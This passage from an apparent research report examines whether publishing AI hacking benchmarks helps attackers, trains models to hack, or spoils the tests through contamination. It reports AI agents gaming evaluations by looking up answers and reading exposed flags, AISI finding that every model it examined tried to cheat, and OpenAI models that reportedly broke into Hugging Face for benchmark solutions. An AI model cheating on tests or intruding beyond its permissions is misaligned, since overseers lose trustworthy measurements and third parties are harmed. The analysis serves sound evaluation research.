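Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. The test included 21 flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200. It also built complete exploits for eight, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built a complete exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

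These results overstate what an ordinary customer could have done, because Anthropic had switched off its safeguards. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, but an attack on the whole browser has to get through more defences. Xiao and colleagues also note that a criminal still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but Lee's experiment gives them some independent support. The Firefox exploits that GLM 5.3 wrote cost about half as much as Anthropic's Windows exploits.

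*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a criminal campaign that began on 31 August, in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management server common in schools and offices. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, set up their own test lab and wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. They first broke in less than four hours after the campaign began. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator needed neither a published exploit nor a ready-made test environment, which weakens the argument that packaging old flaws saves attackers months of work.

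An attacker may sometimes be able to write an exploit without seeing the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available. This is one person's experience with one flaw, but if it is typical, withholding an exploit while publishing a description of an unfixed flaw protects very little, and test builders should treat both the exploit and the description as sensitive until the fix is out.

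### Who still gains from a published exploit

A published exploit helps an attacker least when they have a strong model that can exploit the flaw without it. The published version then saves the attacker a day and perhaps $2,000, which would matter little to a ransomware gang that expects a six-figure payment.

An attacker without such a model may gain much more. Most of the models in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test built one exploit or none, and AI companies' filters block many of the people who would misuse the better ones. An attacker doesn't need an AI company's permission to run a finished exploit. As open-weight models improve, fewer attackers are in this position, and soon they may mostly be people who don't know how to set up an agent. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry about "script kiddies" would then still apply, but to fewer people.

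Even the strongest model in Anthropic's study failed to exploit ten of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. Published exploits for those flaws would have given every attacker something they could not easily have paid a model to produce in June 2026. Test builders should be most careful with these cases, which are unfortunately also the most valuable scientifically, because tasks that the best models rarely solve can still be used to compare the next generation of models.

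An evaluator could therefore estimate the harm of releasing an exploit by giving a good open-weight model the public fix and checking whether it can produce a similar exploit, and at what cost. If the model succeeds cheaply, attackers can do the same, and publication adds little. If it fails, the exploit should stay private for now. This test would measure at least the attackers' side of the rule that Happe and colleagues propose.

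A single failed attempt wouldn't show that a model can't produce an exploit. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at triggering each of 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of them, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the evaluator would have to allow many attempts too. The evaluator would also have to repeat the check when a better open-weight model comes out. The answer can change from "withhold" to "publish" even if no one has installed a fix, because exploits that were once rare have become easy to make.

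## Whether published tasks train models to attack

Criminals increasingly use AI models to write their exploits, so a published test may matter more as training material for models than as instructions for people. Experiments show that practising on such tasks makes a model better at hacking, but not yet how much one more test would add to what models can already learn from public puzzles and bug reports.

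### Two routes from a test to a model

The first route is through text. Developers train language models on large collections of documents, many from the web, so a published task description, run log or write-up (an explanation of how someone solved a task) can accidentally end up in the training data. This may inflate the model's score on that test and may also teach it techniques that work elsewhere.

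One published test would be a tiny part of a model's training data. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained the smaller of its two new models on 48 trillion tokens before any specialised training, according to its technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). If an evaluator published 1,500 run logs of 100,000 tokens each, the logs would amount to about 0.0003% of that total.

In the second route, a developer deliberately trains a model on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times in the runnable environments, and the grader checks which attempts succeeded. The developer then adjusts the model so that the steps it took in successful attempts become more likely. This doesn't require a reference solution, because the model produces the solutions itself.

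Suppose that a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

or about 63% for 100 attempts. Each success is a worked example that the evaluators never wrote.

Withholding the solutions therefore blocks the first route much more than the second. The *MobileCybench* release, for example, left out the exploits and run logs but included the environments and probes, the parts a developer would need for training. A canary string or a licence that forbids training stops only developers who choose to respect it.

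But a model trained by trial and error learns nothing from tasks it never solves or always solves, so Xiaomi's team filters out both kinds. A very hard test is therefore of little use for training a weak model unless the grader gives partial credit. At least one public hacking test has already been used this way. *Mastermind* (2026) describes training that used milestones from the published CyberGym tasks to give partial credit.

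Training a model on a task also requires a good grader. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that developers accept a run for training because it produced the flag, without checking how the agent got it. If the agent found the answer online, the model learns to look up answers. Xiaomi's team wanted to train its models to trigger known bugs but judged CyberGym's grader too unreliable because it sometimes rejected correct inputs. The team built its own check, which *MiMo-V2.6* says "doubles as the RL reward".

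### CTF-Dojo

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that this kind of practice works. (Zhuo later argued that defenders must teach AI agents to hack.) The team, most of them at Amazon, turned 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a public teaching archive into runnable environments. An expert can take an hour to set up one challenge by hand, but the team's AI pipeline took half a second, and 98% of the results passed automatic checks every time.

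Two open-weight models then attempted the challenges and solved 274 of them, with 1,006 successful runs in total. Zhuo and colleagues selected 486 of these runs and trained other open-weight models to imitate them. They left reinforcement learning for later work, but they too used the flag to identify successful runs. The table gives the results for the largest model they trained, which has 32 billion parameters.

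| Test | Level | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |

The overall gain is 9.9 percentage points, though *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites an earlier figure of 11.6. Two smaller models gained 5.6 points each. The largest model solved about 32 more tasks, half of them high-school puzzles, so the training didn't turn it into an expert attacker.

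The effect is still large for so little material. The 486 runs contain at most 16 million tokens, about a tenth of the hypothetical run logs above. They would probably have made no visible difference if they had been spread through a general training collection. The gain also grew almost in proportion to the number of runs, with no sign of levelling off.

Zhuo and colleagues call write-ups crucial for training, especially when weak models produce the runs. They collected 8,361 write-ups from a public website, but these matched only 150 of the 658 challenges. Even so, six models solved an average of 217 challenges when given the matching write-ups as hints, up from 168 without them. The weakest model solved 64% more with the hints.

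The team removed the write-ups from the runs before training, so the write-ups helped only by producing more successful runs to train on. A developer can still train a model without reference solutions, but using one as a hint can produce several useful runs on a task that would otherwise yield none. This is another reason to withhold solutions to the hardest tasks.

Training a model to attack doesn't require a runnable environment either. An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, trained the same base models on 9,464 synthetic runs and did slightly better than CTF-Dojo, with 33.4% for the largest model. The environments and graders let CTF-Dojo use about a twentieth as many examples, which would matter most to a small group without the money to generate thousands.

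Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method lowers "the technical barrier to training powerful cybersecurity agents". They published anyway, arguing that such abilities will soon spread regardless and that open research with safeguards will help defenders more.

### Open-weight models since then

General progress soon overtook CTF-Dojo's results. In later tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each scored 40%. CTF-Dojo's best score on the same test was 17.5%. The test conditions differed, and the newer models are mostly far larger, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

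By summer 2026, open-weight models could carry out many steps of a simulated attack, as well as solve puzzles. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, had averaged step 11, and the leading US models averaged step 28.5.

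Published hacking tasks may have contributed to models' rapid improvement at hacking. Xiaomi trained its models on real bugs, and Moonshot found security tasks among those it had used for reinforcement learning. A developer would have to train a model without such material to find out how much it contributes.

### What happened when Moonshot removed it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software kept rising as Moonshot extended its later training. The company traced the rise to the two routes described above: security text in the general training material and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this description is generous because the training included security tasks.

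Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company didn't want an open release to push hacking ability beyond that of existing models. Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained with the security material, using an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The defences were on, and the models had three attempts at each task.

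The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

K3.1 Pro kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the fuller version had gained over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of domains, and most of its hacking skill seems to have come from that general training. A model that can read a large program, form a theory about it and spend hours testing it already has much of the skill needed to exploit the program.

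The 9.5-point difference may understate what the security material contributed, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. K3 had also presumably read plenty of security text in its original training, which the later cuts didn't affect. But Moonshot removed far more than any one published test contains, so a single test probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. The company cut both kinds of material together, so the result can't show which route mattered more.

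### Whether the biology result carries over

Filtering has worked much better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that touched on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. On questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

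Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and such training usually removed earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text.

There is good reason to expect filtering to help less with hacking. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it was provided to them, for instance in a search result. A hacking agent can usually get the information it needs by reading the source code, running the program and seeing what happens.

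O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents. Some hacking knowledge is like that, such as an unusual way around a particular defence. But much of the skill is ordinary programming and debugging, which no developer of a coding model would remove. The study tested models that weren't agents, using multiple-choice and similar questions about facts, so its results are little evidence about skills of this kind.

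The larger difference is how easily someone could undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle in biology may be getting good data for retraining, and note that the dataset they used and its test cost over $200,000 to make. Hacking data is much cheaper to make, because a computer can check an exploit in seconds and a model can generate its own examples by trial and error. There is no equally quick and safe way to check a biological weapon.

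Published environments could therefore weaken a precaution like Moonshot's. Someone could download K3.1 Pro and train it on public hacking tasks until it regained some of the lost points. Moonshot's 81% is for the model as released, before any such retraining. A useful follow-up would measure how many tasks it takes to get back to 90.5%.

### What one more test adds

The main argument that another test makes little difference is that a lot of material is already public. Xiaomi's team used tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically looks for flaws in open-source programs. CTF-Dojo used challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and its pipeline can convert new ones as the archive grows.

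CTF-Dojo's figures allow a rough estimate for a small set of puzzles. If 658 environments produced a gain of 9.9 points, and the gain is proportional, then another 40 similar challenges would add

9.9 × 40/658 ≈ 0.6 points.

That is for a fairly weak model. A stronger one that already solves most of the puzzles would learn even less from them.

The argument is less convincing for tests that require a complete exploit. The OSS-Fuzz bugs are plentiful because each comes with an input that triggers it, and Xiaomi's models practised only triggering the bugs, which is the first step of an exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* notes that no other kind of security task is available in such numbers. ExploitGym is more than four times as large as any earlier test of exploitation, so it added a lot to the small number of exploitation tasks already public.

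The demand for Bugcrowd's training environments also suggests well-made exploitation tasks are still scarce. The leading companies can buy or build their own, so a public set would mainly benefit smaller developers and people who modify open-weight models. Some of them are academics and defenders.

Another set of CTF puzzles is therefore probably harmless as training material. A large set of exploitation tasks with partial credit may be harmful, but this is a guess, because neither CTF-Dojo nor Moonshot isolated the effect of a single test. CTF-Dojo compared training with no training, and Moonshot removed all its security material at once.

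A controlled comparison could show whether published tasks train models to attack. Researchers would train two copies of an open-weight model for the same number of attempts. One would practise only on material that is already public, and the other on the same material with some of the old tasks replaced by an equal number from the new test. If the new tasks were added without removing old ones, the second copy might improve simply because it had more practice. Both copies would then attempt a private set of attack tasks involving different software, since a higher score on the new test could reflect memorised answers.

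The private set would have to be large. If each copy solves about 30% of 323 tasks, the number in CTF-Dojo's three tests combined, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.6 points:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 323) ≈ 0.036.

Chance would easily hide an effect of 0.6 points. Giving both copies the same tasks and repeating the training several times would help, but the researchers might still need thousands of tasks to detect such a small effect.

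If the effect of a single release is too small to detect, it is probably too small to worry about. The effects of many releases can add up, so it would also be worth testing a year's published tasks together. The researchers should repeat the comparison with a stronger model, which may learn a lot from hard tasks that a weak model learns nothing from. Evaluators could run these comparisons before they release a test, provided they keep the trained copies private.

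## Whether publication spoils the test

Published answers can make a model look better at hacking than it is, because the model may have learned them in training or may find them online during the test. Supporters of withholding tasks see this as a reason for secrecy even when the tasks pose no danger to the public. The evidence supports withholding finished solutions, but it gives much less support for withholding the tasks themselves. In an audit of 1,056 flags that AI agents recovered, most of the undeserved ones came from careless task design, which can also spoil a private test.

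### Contamination, lookup and other shortcuts

Contamination happens in training and is often confused with answer lookup, in which an agent with internet access finds a published solution during the test. CAISI calls lookup "solution contamination", but it separates this from contaminated training data and notes that lookup can occur when a task is newer than the model. Agents can also take shortcuts that require no published answer, such as reading a flag left in an open file or breaking in through an easier flaw than the intended one.

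A contaminated model still knows the old attacks after release, so its score is a fair guide to what it could do to machines that lack the old fixes. But the score poorly predicts the model's skill with flaws nobody has written about, which matter most for OpenAI's "Critical" category, so a company might hold back a model that isn't very dangerous. The company could also miss a real advance, because if memorised answers have already raised one model's score to 80%, a far more capable successor can gain at most 20 points.

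If a model can look up published solutions, its score depends on whether the evaluator allowed internet access, so two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Criminals have internet access too, but they could find the same solution with a search engine, so the model adds little. Human hackers normally look up documentation and known techniques, so an agent tested without internet access may do worse than it would in a real attack.

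Other shortcuts can make a score overstate or understate an agent's hacking skill. Reading an exposed flag takes no such skill. Claude Mythos Preview captured 69 of its flags in ExploitGym by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one, which takes plenty of skill.

CAISI searched its old run logs for runs that succeeded in unintended ways. At least 0.3% of its Cybench runs succeeded by looking up the answer, all by two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. In its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI also found that a Cybench answer was in a configuration file that agents could read. Keeping the tests secret would have prevented the lookups, but not the server crashes or the exposed answer.

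### CTFusion

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) make the most direct comparison of old public tasks with new ones. They entered AI agents in five online CTF competitions in July and August 2025, before anyone had published solutions. All the agents shared one team account. A program between them and the competition server hid each agent's progress from the others and passed on only the first correct flag for each task. Every agent therefore started each task from scratch, and the human players saw only one extra team on the scoreboard.

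For the old tasks, the team used 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The agents had three attempts at each task and could spend up to about $3 on each attempt. They solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

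Contamination may explain part of this 8.1-point gap, but the live tasks were probably also harder. CTFtime, a website that lists competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and users' votes. The average weight was 31.64 for the old competitions and 39.64 for the live ones. Three of the live events had weights of about 24.5, and the other two had weights of 55 and 69.35. In SekaiCTF, which had a weight of 55, five of the six combinations of model and agent program earned no place in the ranking.

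The old tasks show how large an effect difficulty can have. All of them are public, but the agents succeeded in 6.5% of their attempts at tasks from qualifying rounds and only 3.4% of their attempts at tasks from finals. This nearly twofold difference is almost as large as the one between the old and live tasks. Contamination could explain it only if people had published far fewer solutions for the finals. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive and say they could not separate the effects of contamination and difficulty.

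They then gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solved tasks to 130 across the three models. In the logs, the team found 71 lookups. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight. If each lookup accounts for one solved task, the agent solved only 59 tasks without one, fewer than the 68 it solved without web search, so lookups could explain the entire gain.

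The result is weak evidence of how often an agent would look for answers unprompted, because the agent's instructions were to start with a web search. One prompt even included a sample plan that involved researching "techniques and solutions".

In the 71 lookups, the agent fetched the answers during the test rather than recalling them from training. A later paper, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, blurs this distinction by citing the web-search result, together with the 8.1-point gap, in a discussion of how memorised content inflates scores. The distinction matters because an evaluator can stop lookups by blocking the internet, but can't remove what a model memorised in training.

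Lee and colleagues also tried to measure directly how much D-CIPHER relied on memory. They told it not to use prior knowledge of the task and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 35 of 360 tasks, compared with 49 without that instruction, a relative fall of 29%. They attribute much of the fall to recalled solutions, but chance could also account for it. The fall was 3.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent.

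The instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using general security knowledge it needed. Lee and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same instruction on live tasks, which had no published solutions to remember. A similar fall there would have shown that the instruction itself made the agent worse.

All three models were old by late 2026, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available for the last experiment. An agent that solves one live task in 16 gains a lot from published answers. A stronger agent needs them less often, though it may also be better at finding them.

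### CTF-Abacus

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, tested three newer American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three newer Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max). The models made 1,435 attempts at 240 tasks from four public tests, including Cybench. The researchers built a system, CTF-Abacus, to work out from the run logs how each agent had obtained its flag. An AI judge identified the first real attack on the target, and the system checked whether the flag appeared before or after it. Two models from different companies judged every run separately, and human experts settled the cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

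The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The published totals give the following breakdown.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By an attack that the log shows | 770 | 72.9% |
| By reasoning that a human verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| By reading it without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| By recalling it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| By looking it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| By guessing, through a leak, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

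Between 62% and 87% of the flags came with a demonstrated exploit, depending on the test, and Cybench had the lowest share. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' ranking considerably (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.60). A government that compares models by flag count could therefore worry about the wrong one.

Most of the undeserved flags were left exposed. Publication didn't cause that and may help to fix it, as the corrections to *CVE-Bench* suggest. A faulty setup also contributed to one of the eight lookups. The agent couldn't reach its target on Cybench, so it went to the competition organisers' public files and found a write-up there.

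The study found only nine recalled flags, which shows that models rarely repeat memorised flags, even from famous public tests, but not how often they remember how to solve a task. A flag is an arbitrary string and so is hard to memorise, but a model can remember the method explained in a write-up and apply it. An agent that did so would carry out a real attack, and CTF-Abacus would count it as a demonstrated exploit.

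The judges can also be wrong. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the runs judged to demonstrate an exploit and 86.7% of those judged not to. On very easy tasks, even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. These problems are unlikely to be large enough to raise the number of recalled flags from nine to hundreds.

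### Tasks with and without published solutions

If memorised methods matter a lot, models should do better on tasks whose solutions are online. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 CTF tasks about breaking encryption. The organisers had published official solutions for 85 of them but not the other 65. Seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 attempted all 150.

Every model did worse on the tasks with published solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 47% of those tasks and 68% of the others. Across all 17 models, the rates were 27% and 42%. (The paper's table gives DeepSeek V3 a rate of 10.6% on both groups, but its count for the tasks without published solutions is nine out of 65, or 13.8%.) Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores.

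That conclusion is too strong, because a published solution can't plausibly make a task harder. The two groups must differ in some other way. Perhaps organisers are more likely to publish solutions to hard tasks, or competitions that publish solutions set harder tasks. That difference shifted the scores by at least 15 points, which could easily hide a contamination effect of five or ten. Competitors may also have published write-ups for some of the 65 tasks without official solutions.

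The team has since published its own solutions to all 150 tasks, which makes a better experiment possible. Someone could now test models trained after that release on both groups of tasks. If contamination is important, newer models should improve more on the 65 tasks whose official solutions were missing before than on the 85 that already had solutions online. Comparing improvements would largely remove the effect of the difference in difficulty between the groups, though scores already near the maximum would have little room to rise.

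### SWE-bench Verified

This has already happened with ordinary coding tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 and used it to track progress under the framework that guides its safety decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other companies to do the same (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

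One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced either the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but not the share of tasks affected, so the experiment shows that every model had seen some answers but doesn't measure how much this helped them.

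The other reason was bad grading. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that hadn't seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

The two faults are worse together, because when a grader accepts only one arbitrary version of a fix, a model that remembers the official version has an advantage that skill cannot replace. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test. Contamination can therefore matter little while models are weak but a great deal near the top of the scale, where companies compare their newest models.

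OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It did so on 8 July 2026, less than five months after the original advice, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The main problem was again careless construction.

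Models can also look up existing solutions during a test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the existing fix, usually from the web. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the record of later changes to the code, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. Cursor promotes its own private test, but the audit did not favor its own model, whose score fell by 20.7 points, more than Opus 4.8's.

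These figures also show that counting lookups overstates how much they inflate the score. If 63% of the successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes contributed about 55 points to the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fixes. The same is probably true of some of the 71 lookups in *CTFusion*.

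Models may also be looking up solutions more often in hacking tests, though the evidence is mixed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, for instance by searching online for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to make more of these attempts. It reads the logs by hand before publishing a score, and to its knowledge no such attempt has inflated a published result. These attempts can still have consequences beyond a wrong score. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had inferred that the company held ExploitGym's solutions.

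SWE-bench's bug fixes were public before the test existed, so keeping the test secret would have protected it only slightly. The same is true of CTF puzzles with old write-ups. Most real flaws, however, have no public exploit, so an evaluator who publishes a reference exploit may be releasing the only copy of the answer. ExploitGym avoids this risk for the many tasks that have no reference exploit.

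### Live competitions and newer tasks

Evaluators can avoid contamination in a public test by using tasks too new for a model to have seen, such as those from live competitions. CTFtime listed 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, and at least 45 of them ran on software that *CTFusion* supports. Live competitions also let evaluators compare models with people. In UIUCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA placed 335th, and 642 of the 985 teams solved at least one task.

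However, a live competition happens only once. Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and anyone who tests a new model next year will have to use different tasks. A higher score might then reflect a better model or an easier competition. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live tests and using fixed ones as a supplement. That is sensible for competition puzzles, but they are a limited guide to attacks on real software.

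For real flaws, evaluators can choose tasks dated after the model's training data ends. The latest SCONE-bench does this. In May 2026, Anthropic tested its models on 12 thefts from smart contracts reported after 1 January, by which time the training data of every model in the comparison had ended. Claude Mythos Preview was the only one to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next model. Contamination can't explain the difference, because no model could have learned about these thefts in training.

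Cheng and colleagues published the 12 tasks along with the results, so models trained on later data may have seen them. The loss is small here because the best model already exploits all 12, so the test can't measure a better one. Twelve is also very few tasks, and the total depends heavily on which contracts held the most money.

A later date doesn't stop an agent with internet access from reading about the thefts online, so evaluators need both a late date and a restricted connection. Cursor blocked everything except the sites that host standard software packages, so the agent could still install its tools.

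Dates can also help measure contamination in a test that is already public. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that models did better on programming problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but only if the problems were older than the training cutoff. The analysis also accounted for how hard each problem was, which *AICrypto* did not. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of penetration testing, compares the dates of public flaws with models' cutoffs. Outsiders need the date and result for each task to do this kind of analysis, not just an overall score.

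The new tasks that best avoid contamination are also the most dangerous to publish. Suppose a model's training data ends on 1 January and a company tests it on 1 July, using flaws whose fixes came out in between. If half of the remaining unfixed installations update every 30 days, as in the earlier example, fewer than 2% of installations are still exposed to the oldest flaw, but all of them are exposed to the newest. SCONE-bench mostly avoids this problem because the thefts had already happened, but a test of browsers or operating systems would face it.

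Evaluators can reduce the conflict by running the tasks while the flaws are new, publishing the scores immediately, and releasing the tasks several months later, when most people have installed the fixes. By then the next generation of models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws anyway, so releasing the tasks would make the test only slightly less useful. Heldt and colleagues could also release their private environments once the flaws have fixes.

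The evaluators would then need a new set of tasks for each generation of models, and would also have to run the older models on it, which is possible only if the company still offers them. The comparison would be fair because the new tasks are just as unfamiliar to the older models.

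## Whether held-out and gated tests stay closed

An evaluator who wants a hacking test to last can hold it out (keep the tasks private) or gate it (give it only to approved people who accept certain conditions). Either way, the answers can leak when people store the tasks, run models on them or share them with colleagues. The usual protections work fairly well against accidental leaks, but much less well against a person or an AI agent trying to get the answers. Evaluators also have few reliable ways to notice a leak.

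| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Training by developers who filter for the string | Training by other developers, or on copies without the string |
| Encrypted file with a public password | Automatic collection by web crawlers | Anyone who enters the password |
| Licence that forbids training | Use by developers who obey it | Use by anyone else |
| Approved access | Anonymous downloads | Leaks by approved users, and theft from the host |
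| Grading on the evaluator's server | Downloading the answers | Working the answers out from the tasks |
| Secure hardware | An AI company reading the tasks during a test | Theft from the evaluator's own files |

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that test builders put in their files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks with the same string in every task. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. Outsiders can later ask the model to complete the string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so a model that completes it correctly must have seen it.

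Models released in late 2025 could still recite the BIG-bench canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro could recite it reliably. A follow-up, *Reasons to care about canary strings*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could too, as could GPT-4 and two older Claude models. The Claude result is puzzling because Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that it filters for these strings.

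The first post concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data. That is possible, but the canary string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, so a model could have learned it without seeing any of the tasks. The follow-up reports that Google chooses not to filter for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google removes text containing the test questions, and considers this the stronger method.

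Searching for the questions catches copies that have lost their canary string. But a developer can search only for questions it already has, which rules out a private test, and a search for matching text can miss reworded questions. The canary string is more useful when private tasks leak, because a developer can recognise it in a file it has never seen, as long as the leaker didn't remove it. The commenter would use both methods.

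A model's failure to recite the canary string is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the test, because it may have learned how to solve the task without memorising the string beside it. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), how well a model memorises a canary depends greatly on how the canary is embedded in the surrounding text, and it is uncertain what this implies about other training material.

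### Encrypted files and licences

Web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training, copy whatever they can read. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. The password can be public because crawlers don't generally enter passwords. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

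The method takes almost no effort and protects the test in advance, whereas detection comes too late to save it. But Jacovi and colleagues assume that everybody involved wants clean test data, and leave protection against adversaries to others. That was reasonable for the language tests they had in mind. A hacking test also has to be kept from criminals and from AI agents that have internet access during the test, and both can enter a password.

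Jacovi and colleagues propose adding a "no derivatives" licence, which lets people pass on the encrypted file but not publish an unencrypted or altered version. The licence also makes it harder to build new tests from old ones. Such a licence could have prevented *HackWorld*, for instance, from publishing adapted versions of the public challenges it used.

### Approved access: PostExploitBench

With gated access, a person decides who gets the files. OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench* tests what an AI agent can do in a network after the first break-in, when an attacker tries to move from one machine to others. Its files include vulnerable services and material for checking whether an attack worked. OpenCyberRange distributes them through Hugging Face, asks applicants for an institutional or organisational email address, and reviews each request by hand.

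Applicants must agree to use the test only for lawful, authorised evaluation in controlled environments. They may not redistribute the files, expose the vulnerable services to the public internet or attack other people's systems. They also may not use the test, or any outputs or run logs from it, to train a model, improve an agent or build a dataset.

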